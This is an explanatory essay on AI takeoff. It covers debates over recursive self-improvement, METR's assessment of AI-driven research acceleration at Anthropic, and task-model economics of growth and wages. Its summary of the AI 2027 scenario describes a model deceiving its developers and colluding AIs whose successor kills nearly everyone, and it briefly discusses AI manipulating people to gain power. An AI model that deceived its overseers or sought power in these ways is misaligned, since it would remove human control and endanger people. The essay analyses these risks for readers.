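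In a debate that began in 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about returns without such data. Yudkowsky reasoned from evolution that a fairly small change in design can bring an enormous gain, since human brains are only three or four times as large as those of chimpanzees, but people build cities and rockets. Hanson thought that people owed most of their power to culture, the many small pieces of knowledge they accumulate and share. He thought an AI would need many such pieces too, and that no single insight would supply them.

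In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano also argued that evolution was not selecting apes for their ability to develop technology, so the jump from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence about companies that pursue a goal deliberately. He thought that before anyone built an AI that was excellent at research, someone would probably have built a slightly worse one and put it to use. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year.

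Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but output that doubles in four years grows by 19% a year, compared with about 3% today. He accepted that AI would speed up its own development but rejected the idea that it would do so suddenly, in a world that earlier AI had hardly changed.

### Chips and experiments

The r model assumes that AI researchers who are twice as capable will do twice as much research on the same chips. But researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

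The model can allow for a limit on the number of experiments researchers can run. Suppose that, because of this limit, doubling the researchers' ability multiplies the speed of research by only 2^a, where a is below 1. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. If a = 0.5 and r = 1.3, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last, instead of 15% less time. With a = 0.5, progress accelerates only if r is above 2. If the speed of research depends only on experiments, a is zero, and with r = 1.3 each doubling takes 1.7 times as long as the last.

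Defenders of the intelligence explosion can answer that good researchers waste fewer experiments and that better software lets each experiment use less computing. Nobody knows how much computing this could save. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, tried to measure how well researchers' work can replace computing, but their results were inconclusive.

Some algorithms may also help only when a model is large. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing used for training. With T = 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 20 adds nothing. At that point, even a laboratory full of brilliant AI researchers could not increase capability further until it had more chips.

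World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Better AI also earns money that developers can spend on chips, which creates a second feedback loop. This loop is slower because it depends on building factories and power stations and getting planning permission. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects.

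### Has the loop started to speed things up?

Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to work out what acceleration would require to sustain itself without any growth in staff or computing. If r is about 1, research productivity must rise by more than 1% for every 1% improvement in algorithms. Because a 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points to the index, research productivity must rise by about 15% for each point.

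Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic staff said in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive, and the best Claude model in the calculation scored 16 points more than the one released in February 2025, when coding agents had little clear effect. A 9% rise per point, compounded over 16 points, gives the fourfold gain. Reaching the threshold would have required about an elevenfold gain over the same period. The staff probably overestimated the benefit, so the true figure is probably below 9%, but Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

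Later surveys reported larger productivity gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double the gain they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Cunningham's formula, a doubling of productivity would exceed the threshold if the newer model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that these figures come from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence.

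Anthropic uses a simpler test in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules it wrote for itself. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses a threshold when its AI improves twice as fast as in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and AI's own work plausibly explains the difference. In August 2026 Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this point, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. That is compatible with Claude leading 26% of the research, because even if that part had taken no time, the other 74% would have limited the whole to 1.35 times its former speed, apart from any help Claude gave with the rest.

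METR disputed the company's conclusion in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the main source for the estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled. For that assessment, METR's staff spent 11 weeks with access to test scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees.

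Scores on Anthropic's own version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 after allowing for other uncertainties. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

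Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR also warned that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

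Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, acknowledged this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also reported METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Salvaggio points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is not paid for such work, although AI companies give it free access to their models.

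Computing may still explain part of the change. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, mentions critics who attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on computing, which has grown even faster. METR's finding counters this explanation only for the computing used in training, and running thousands of AI assistants also takes chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows daily AI spending for the median researcher rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. If much of a company's speed-up depends on buying more computing, the acceleration will last only as long as the company can keep buying more.

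Ramez Naam was sceptical of an intelligence explosion in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which appeared a few weeks before METR's assessment. In his view, OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on real research tasks, even as their benchmark scores rose. Both findings may be right, since METR measured well-specified tasks and research projects seldom have clear specifications.

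Other researchers expect AI to manage these harder tasks too. In a September 2026 paper, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, wrote that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, according to therandomarchivist's personal blog, *2027*. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model with that rating would help as much as giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, which is well short of replacing the researchers.

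Even clear evidence that AI has doubled the pace of AI research would not settle whether an explosion is under way. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence would arrive within a year on a "naive extrapolation". But AI could double the pace once and then run out of easy gains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion, having changed its mind several times during the assessment. There is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at Anthropic, but only weak evidence about whether the speed-up will keep growing.

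### From capability to power

A system could become superhuman at AI research without becoming much better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which produce most economic value. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, because software and mathematics give quick and reliable feedback. AI might then solve old mathematical problems and design new materials while progress in messier fields stayed slow.

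Broad intelligence may not bring power either. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk that attacks Bostrom's book, describes a chain of reasoning in which a machine very quickly passes human intelligence and then manipulates people to reach its own goals. In reply, the talk gives the example of Stephen Hawking, who was one of the cleverest people alive but could not have reasoned an unwilling cat into its carrier.

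The example is less reassuring from the cat's side, because although cats win many individual struggles, people decide where cats live, what they eat and whether they breed. People gained this control through tools, organisation and numbers, and software that can copy itself might acquire all three. People might also hand over authority to an AI without being tricked. If its advice is usually better than human judgment, companies and governments that follow it will tend to beat those that don't.

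How much economic power AI would bring depends on how many tasks still need people and how quickly firms and institutions adopt it. Both factors could delay the effects by years, even if AI research accelerated rapidly.

### Would an early lead last?

Hanson doubted that one project could outgrow the rest of the world. He imagined a company with tools so good that it could use them to improve the tools themselves. He argued that real companies of this kind had existed, but that they still depended on outside suppliers and customers, and their ideas leaked to competitors. Yudkowsky thought AI was different because it could improve the intelligence that makes all the other improvements, all inside one building.

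The r model shows what each of them requires. Suppose two companies follow the same path, with one six months ahead, and neither learns from the other. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is twice as capable as its rival. The table shows the leader's advantage after ten doublings.

| r | Leader's capability compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| 1.3 | About 11 times |
| 1.0 | 2 times |
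| 0.7 | 1.04 times |

The lead stays at six months throughout, but six months matters far more when progress accelerates. If progress slows, an early start eventually hardly matters. Whether the advantage lasts therefore depends largely on whether returns diminish, so anyone who doubts the intelligence explosion should also doubt that a single company would take over.

Leaks and imitation would shrink all three figures. McCandlish's reason for the redactions suggests Anthropic thinks rivals could use what it has learned. OpenAI matched Anthropic's record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in the same month Anthropic set it, so any lead among released models looked short in late 2026. A company could be further ahead with systems it had not released.

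Christiano's gradual takeoff also makes a lasting lead less likely. By the time anyone had superintelligence, other companies and governments would already be using systems nearly as good for business and defence. If progress accelerated, a lasting lead could become more likely, since being even briefly ahead might then mean having a much more capable system.

### AI 2027 and AI 2040

AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, turns these premises into a story with dates. The project's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI and written an earlier forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes that forecast as garbled in places but basically a reasonable history of the years that followed. This judgement is not independent, because the blog's author helped write *AI 2027*.

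In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses each generation of its AI to build the next. AI surpasses human programmers in March 2027. By September it makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, and superintelligence arrives by the end of the year. When staff find signs that one model is deceiving them, a small committee has to decide whether to continue, and the story has a different ending for each decision.

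| Effect on society | What happens in *AI 2027* | Premise that produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Growth | Output soars from 2028 as AI directs the construction of robot factories | Capability converts into economic power |
| Employment | Junior programmers struggle in 2026; AI later displaces workers in general, whom governments support from rising tax revenue | Capability converts into economic power |
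| Concentration of power | A few executives and officials control the leading AI, unless it takes control from them | An early lead lasts, and capability converts into political power |
| Time to correct mistakes | About nine months from superhuman programming to superintelligence | AI does AI research, and returns hold up |

If the committee does not slow down, the American and Chinese AIs eventually agree on a joint successor. In mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories. If the committee slows down, researchers build a safer system, but a small group then controls the most powerful technology in the world.

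In the story, an ordinary engineering fault becomes a disaster mainly because the company has too little time to investigate it. If r were below 1, the company would find the same signs of deception but have years to investigate them. The extreme growth depends less on the speed of the research, since robot factories could multiply just as fast after a thirty-year takeoff as after a nine-month one.

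According to SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040*, the project's 2026 successor, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. It calls for an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The deal would weaken the feedback loop without relying on diminishing returns, and it would give countries less reason to race for a lead. The delay would only postpone the later effects on employment, but it would give workers and governments more than a decade longer to prepare.

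The predictions in *AI 2027* have had mixed results so far. In April 2025 Kokotajlo predicted that AI would be better than people at everything "by the end of 2027 or so" (The Star, *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead*, 2025), though he and his co-authors also said it could well take longer. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events predicted for the end of 2027 would happen around spring 2029.

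METR's assessment points the other way. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi calls a doubled pace of AI progress several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. But the multipliers in *AI 2027* count only progress in algorithms, which the scenario takes to be about half of all AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing. If computing grows as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. *AI 2027* expected that in January 2027, about three months after the period METR assessed. At the bottom of METR's range, an overall pace of 1.3 times, algorithms would be improving only 1.6 times as fast as before, and actual progress would be behind the scenario.

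## Why does automating some tasks differ from automating all of them?

People who expect a takeoff usually expect the economy to grow many times faster than it does now. Economists examine such claims with the task model, which treats production as a set of separate tasks. A restaurant, for example, has to buy food, cook it, serve it, wash up and keep accounts, and a person or a machine can do each of these. Automating a task means that a machine does it instead of a person. A bottleneck task, or weak link, is one that machines cannot yet do and that limits the output of everything that depends on it. If machines cannot cook, even a restaurant with perfect accounting software can serve only as many meals as its cooks can prepare.

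### A rule for small improvements

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to add up the effects of many small improvements. When an activity becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by roughly the size of the improvement times the activity's share of the economy. If invoicing accounts for 2% of the economy and new software makes it 10% more efficient, total output rises by about 0.2%.

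The rule works because the software frees labour and equipment worth about 0.2% of the economy. Where those resources go next hardly matters, since in an efficient economy an extra hour of work is worth about the same in every use. This reasoning holds only while the change is too small to alter what an hour of work is worth elsewhere.

Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied Hulten's rule to the next ten years of AI, using a formula that multiplies four inputs to give the gain in total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put different numbers into the same formula and got a result almost ten times as large. The table uses the inputs from an early version of Acemoglu's paper.

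| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect | 19.9% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks for which using AI will pay | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs when firms use it | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of the cost of these tasks | 57% | 57% | 1.0 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** | **9.7** |

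Based on the first two inputs, AI would affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks in Acemoglu's estimate and 30% in the other. Spread over ten years, the total gains would add 0.07 and 0.68 percentage points to annual growth.

The share of tasks that AI can affect makes the most difference. If Acemoglu had changed only this input to 60%, his total would have tripled to 2.1%. His own figure comes from a study that rated whether language models could greatly shorten individual tasks, while the 60% comes from a study of the abilities that jobs require. Nearly all office work requires reading and reasoning, so such a measure can count a task even if no program can finish it. The 60% is also a share of tasks rather than of the economy's output, and Aghion and Bunel assume that the two shares are similar.

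Acemoglu's second input has a bigger weakness. His 23% is the share of computer-vision tasks for which AI would have saved American firms money at the prices of the time, so using it for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI will not get cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22% a year, as Aghion and Bunel assume, the share rises to about half.

The estimates of savings come from a few experiments. Acemoglu averaged a gain of 40% in a writing experiment with one of 14% among the customer-support staff described earlier. Aghion and Bunel added an experiment with programmers, where the gain was 56%, and used a later, higher figure for customer support. Acemoglu worries that even his average is too high, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and check. Harder tasks, such as treating a patient with several illnesses, have no such clear measure of success. The published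 version of his paper puts the ten-year gain at 0.66% at most, and below 0.53% after allowing for harder tasks.

Another way to estimate the gain is to look at earlier technologies. Aghion and Bunel note that labour productivity in Europe grew by 1.8% a year before the spread of electricity and by 3.1% during it. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4% to 2.2% as computers and the internet spread. If AI had a similar effect, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year for about a decade. The economist Jonathan Haskel and his colleagues estimate the long-run gain at up to 1 point a year in the United States and 0.3 in Europe, according to MS2Discovery's announcement of a lecture by Haskel. Gains of this size would matter a great deal to a finance minister, but they are all far below what a takeoff would require.

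### What the statistics can show so far

Hulten's rule also gives a rough estimate of how much AI should already have raised productivity. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) estimate that by mid-2026 AI could affect tasks accounting for 14% of American pay, and that it did about 10% of the work on them. They estimate that AI cut the cost of that work by 26% to 36%, an efficiency gain of 0.30 to 0.45 on a logarithmic scale. Labour receives about 60% of national income, so the total productivity gain is 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × (0.30 to 0.45), or between 0.25% and 0.4%.

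On the paper's assumption that American total factor productivity would grow by about 1% a year without AI, AI has so far added the equivalent of three to five months of ordinary growth over more than two years. An effect this small is hard to find in national statistics, which also change with recessions, shifts in hiring and data revisions. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review by the economist Alex Imas, adds that coding agents such as Claude Code are too recent to appear in the data.

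The statistics are therefore consistent with both Acemoglu's forecast and the early years of a much larger change. The 10% estimate is uncertain. In late 2025 about 18% of American firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks, so the team had to guess how much of the work AI did.

### What happens when tasks become free

Hulten's rule covers small improvements. We can illustrate large ones with a hypothetical economy of 100 tasks, each done by one worker and accounting for 1% of costs. AI then makes some of these tasks free.

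The result depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, which means that tasks substitute poorly for one another, total output Y follows a simple formula:

1/Y = the sum of sᵢ/yᵢ over all tasks

Here sᵢ is a task's original share of costs, and yᵢ is how much of the task the economy does now relative to before. Y is total output on the same scale, so yᵢ and Y both start at 1. The formula works like adding up the time for a journey with many stages, where even infinite speed on some stages doesn't shorten the others.

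Suppose automation lets the economy do unlimited amounts of 50 tasks. Their terms in the sum fall to zero, which leaves 1/Y = 0.5, so output doubles. The 50 workers who used to do these tasks can now join the 50 who do the rest. With two workers on each remaining task, the economy does twice as much of it, and output doubles again, to four times its original level.

If the free tasks originally made up a share s of costs, each of these two steps multiplies output by 1/(1 − s), so together they multiply it by 1/(1 − s)². The table also shows the result for an elasticity of 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks tighter.

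| Share of tasks that become free | Output if freed workers stay idle (elasticity 0.5) | Output if they move (elasticity 0.5) | Output if they move (elasticity 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.11 times | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times | 2.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times | 27 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times | 720 times |

In the example, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by 11%, but output reaches 4 times its original level at 50% automation and 100 times at 90%. Extending the early trend in a straight line would predict only about a doubling at 50% and nearly a tripling at 90%. The first 5% of tasks was a twentieth of the work people did, but going from 90% to 95% removes half of the work they have left. As the automated share approaches 100%, output grows without limit.

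Hulten's rule, applied with the original cost shares, overstates the gains when AI keeps improving at the same tasks. Suppose AI makes half of the tasks 100 times as efficient and never learns to do the others. The rule predicts a tenfold rise in output. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, output rises only 3.3 times, and no further improvement in those tasks can take it past 4 times. Because the remaining tasks limit output, automating the last few raises it far more than the rule predicts.

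The example leaves out capital, energy, demand and time. Programmers who retrain as nurses need hospitals to work in, so doubling the number of workers will not double output unless the amount of equipment doubles too. AI uses chips and electricity, so it is never free. People might prefer to work less rather than buy four times as much of everything. Retraining takes years, and in the meantime output would be closer to the column for idle workers, or even below it.

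Nobody knows the right elasticity either. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that estimates fall both below and above 1. At an elasticity of 1 or more, making even one task free would give unlimited output. This is absurd if a "task" is something like bookkeeping, which is a good reason to think the elasticity is below 1 for most of the economy.

### More code, but not more users

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has changed programming more than most other work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by up to 180%, but that releases of finished software had risen by only 30% and downloads had not risen to match.

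The formula from the example can produce a gap of this size. If writing code makes up 36% of the cost of a release and everything else stays at its old pace, then 2.8 times as much code gives 1/Y = 0.36/2.8 + 0.64, or 0.77, so releases rise by 30%. A share of 36% is plausible, since programmers also have to decide what to build, review each other's work and fix what breaks.

This agreement is not strong evidence for the model, because one could choose a share to fit almost any pair of numbers, and 180% was the largest increase rather than a typical one. Coding activity is also a poor measure of useful work, since an agent may write 300 lines where a person would have written 100. But the bottleneck idea does predict the direction of the result, and the amount of code at Anthropic has also risen far more than the estimated pace of progress.

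The downloads suggest that people's time is another bottleneck, since AI that writes an app in an afternoon does not give anyone more hours to use it. More hopeful explanations are that new software may take time to gain users, and that some of it may be made for a single company or person, in which case downloads would not reflect its value.

### Growth with weak links

The worked example compares an economy before and after automation. Growth models also cover the years in between, when firms build machines and researchers invent better ones. An early model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that growth could remain steady even if automation never stopped. Each newly automated task gives machines a larger role, but the tasks they already do become cheap and take up a smaller share of total spending. In their model, growth becomes explosive if AI fully automates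 both research and the production of goods.

Jones and Tonetti (2026) tried to measure these forces in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. If machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950, total factor productivity would have grown 87% less. Most of the benefit came from moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, whose productivity rose at least 3 percentage points a year faster.

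Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a method they call "heroic", and they describe their paper as preliminary. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but machines have clearly taken over a great deal of work since 1950 without taking most of the income.

Jones and Tonetti then simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income in that simulation becomes infinite before 2060 if machines eventually take over every task. No real economy could have infinite income, so the model is no longer a useful guide by then.

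These simulations use an elasticity of 0.3 and include the feedback from automation to research. Growth accelerates slowly because people improve at only 0.5% a year in the tasks they still do. Someone who expects a takeoff can answer that strong AI would be unlike any earlier machine, including computers. The simulations cannot rule this out because they use past rates of improvement.

### Wages before and after the last task

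In the worked example, workers receive all the gains because free AI earns nothing for its owners. Wages therefore rise as much as output, to 100 times their original level when AI does 90% of tasks for free. In *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs*, Benjamin Jones (2026) makes a related argument that falling prices and bottlenecks could make automation good for workers.

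Once machines can do every task, their cost limits what people can earn. If a machine can do any job for $5 an hour, no employer will pay a person more than $5 an hour for the same work. Wages for the last bottleneck tasks could therefore rise for decades, then fall sharply once those tasks are automated too. Workers who had seen every earlier wave of automation raise pay would have nothing in their experience to warn them of the fall.

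Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) models an economy in which tasks differ in complexity and AI gradually learns to do harder ones. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have an upper limit and AI reaches it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall before that point if automation displaces workers faster than the economy adds the machines and buildings that make their remaining work valuable.

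Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that computing can do all economically valuable work. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing expands, it takes over all the bottleneck work, while people may keep some of the supplementary work. Fortune (2026) quotes his suggestion that much of today's work "may never be automated" because it is not essential for future growth.

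In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work. If that computing could bring in $30 an hour elsewhere, the person's work would be worth about $30 an hour. Pay might be higher or lower than today, but labour's share of income falls towards zero because computing can grow without limit and the number of people cannot. Suppose workers together earn 60 units every year, while income from computing starts at 40 units and doubles every year. After ten years, income from computing is about 41,000 units, and labour's share has fallen from 60% to 0.15% even though workers' pay has not fallen.

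| Model | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, with steady but incomplete automation | Rise with output | Settles at a stable level |
| Jones and Tonetti, if people always keep some essential tasks | Rise, eventually at the slow rate at which people improve | Rises towards 100% |
| Jones and Tonetti, if machines take over every task | Cannot exceed the cost of a machine that does the same work | Falls to zero |
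| Korinek and Suh | Rise as long as enough complex tasks remain; collapse under full automation | Depends on whether complex tasks remain |
| Restrepo | Approach the value of the computing that could replace a person | Falls towards zero |

Restrepo, like Jones and Tonetti, allows for work that people never lose, but they reach opposite conclusions about labour's share because they differ on whether the rest of the economy depends on that work. Jones and Tonetti's examples are rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If every data centre needs human electricians, the electricians' pay will rise with the value of data centres. But if people keep only jobs such as acting or waiting at tables, the machine economy can grow without them. They may still earn a good living, but their share of total income will shrink.

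### Wages on the way there

Most people will care more about the next few years than about the limit. Korinek and colleagues simulated three scenarios for the United States up to the start of 2030, in which AI affects only cognitive work such as management, sales and office jobs. The table shows changes relative to a future without AI.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI affects, measured by pay | 4% | 12% | 30% |
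| Annual growth of output (2% without AI) | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Total factor productivity | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Stock of capital | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour's share of income (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, output is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, but workers' total income is almost unchanged because nearly all the gain goes to the owners of capital. An office worker who loses a job cannot quickly become an electrician, so wages fall in the occupations people are trying to leave and rise in those that need more staff.

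AI hurts wages most when it is only a little cheaper than the people it replaces. Economists call this "so-so automation". A company that replaces a clerk who costs $30 an hour with software that costs $29 saves only $1 an hour, but the clerk loses the whole wage. If the software cost $1, the company would save $29, and this money would create demand for other work. A more capable AI can therefore be better for wages than a mediocre one, as long as there is still other work for people to do.

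Anthropic's research institute published these scenarios without assigning them probabilities. The scenarios leave out robots, financial crises and some of the feedback between AI and research, so they cannot produce an intelligence explosion even if one is possible. Research has little effect on growth in all three, largely because of their assumptions.

### Could output double every year?

Takeoff forecasts have high growth rates even compared with the extreme scenario. In Christiano's slow takeoff, for example, world output doubles in four years and later in one. The worked example shows how fast automation would have to spread to produce such growth by itself.

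With an elasticity of 0.5, output doubles each time the share of tasks that people still do falls by 29%. AI would have to take over about 8% of the remaining tasks each year to double output in four years, or 29% to double it in one year. With an elasticity of 0.3, the figures are 11% and 38%. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American firms have automated about 1.7% of their remaining tasks a year since 1950. Even their simulation based on the computer industry starts at 4% a year.

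The example makes two favorable assumptions, that automated tasks become free and that workers move to other tasks immediately. In reality, automation would have to be even faster to produce the same growth, unless some growth also came from another source, most likely investment. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, productivity is only 13% higher than without AI, and much of the extra output comes from a 56% larger capital stock.

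AI that does only cognitive work could therefore produce a burst of rapid growth, but the burst would end once AI was doing all the cognitive tasks. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive labour at about a third of the economy. If AI did all of it for free and the displaced workers stayed idle, output would rise once, by about 19% if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, or by 50% if it is 0.5. In the worked example, where the displaced workers all find other jobs, output would rise to 2.25 times its original level. Spread over ten years, even that is about 8% growth a year.

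To keep doubling, the economy would need machines that also do the physical work, including building more machines. Its growth would then depend on how quickly a set of factories, mines and power stations could produce another set like itself. If this took a year, output could double every year without human workers, until land, energy or raw materials ran short. The robot factories in *AI 2027* are therefore compatible with the task model, but superintelligent software could not sustain this growth without also solving robotics and getting the robots built.

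Bottlenecks limit the harm AI can do much less than they limit growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that faster growth requires machines to take over the vast majority of weak links, while an attacker needs to break only one. Malicious users could do great harm with an AI that was superhuman at programming and ordinary at everything else, even if it added little to total output.

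## How quickly do new capabilities change a society?

The worked example of an automated economy assumed that firms use AI for a task as soon as AI can do it. Real firms often take years, and the best-known argument against a sudden transformation rests on this delay. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight Institute in April 2025. They call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Five months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they stressed that they expect profound effects, including many nobody can foresee. But they think these effects will take decades, and that people can stay in control of them.

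### From method to institution

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a discovery to a changed society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*, which is based on their essay.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Language models | The cost of computing; researchers who crowd around popular ideas |
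| Product | A code editor with AI | Costly errors; know-how that nobody has written down |
| Early use | People making simple apps with AI | The time it takes to learn a tool and change habits |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, professions and laws that have to change together |

Products take longest to develop when mistakes can cause serious harm. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving and learning from the data they collected, but this took more than two decades because companies could not let cars that drove badly practise freely on public roads.

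Some mistakes appear only once people use a product. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its test results depended partly on doctors who had noticed the sepsis first.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, a doctor and blogger who helped write *AI 2027*, disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. He points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the cars' slow progress may show only that current AI needs far more data than people do, and future systems might need less.

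He is probably right about learning, but a company also has to show that its cars are safe. Roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. At that rate, the chance of no deaths in 300 million miles is e⁻³, or about 5%, so a fleet would have to drive about that far without a death before its owner could be 95% confident that it was no more dangerous than human drivers. A thousand cars that each drove 50,000 miles a year would need six years. A bigger fleet would finish sooner but put more people at risk if the cars turned out to be dangerous.

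Institutions can be even slower to change. Air traffic control still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. The obstacle is getting many organisations to change at once, and better software would not remove it.

This argument does not depend on AI research slowing down. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 was not a good reason to adopt their view, and that a breakthrough the next day would not be a good reason to reject it. They apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, since an AI that improves its own design does not thereby shorten a drug trial or amend a law. But they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if such self-improvement is achieved.

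Some readers think the word "normal" implies too little change. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* argues that it is the wrong word if AI gradually becomes able to replace people in much of what they do. This is a fair objection to the title *AI as Normal Technology*, but it does not address the claim about speed.

### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example comes from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric generators in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about two more decades to reach half.

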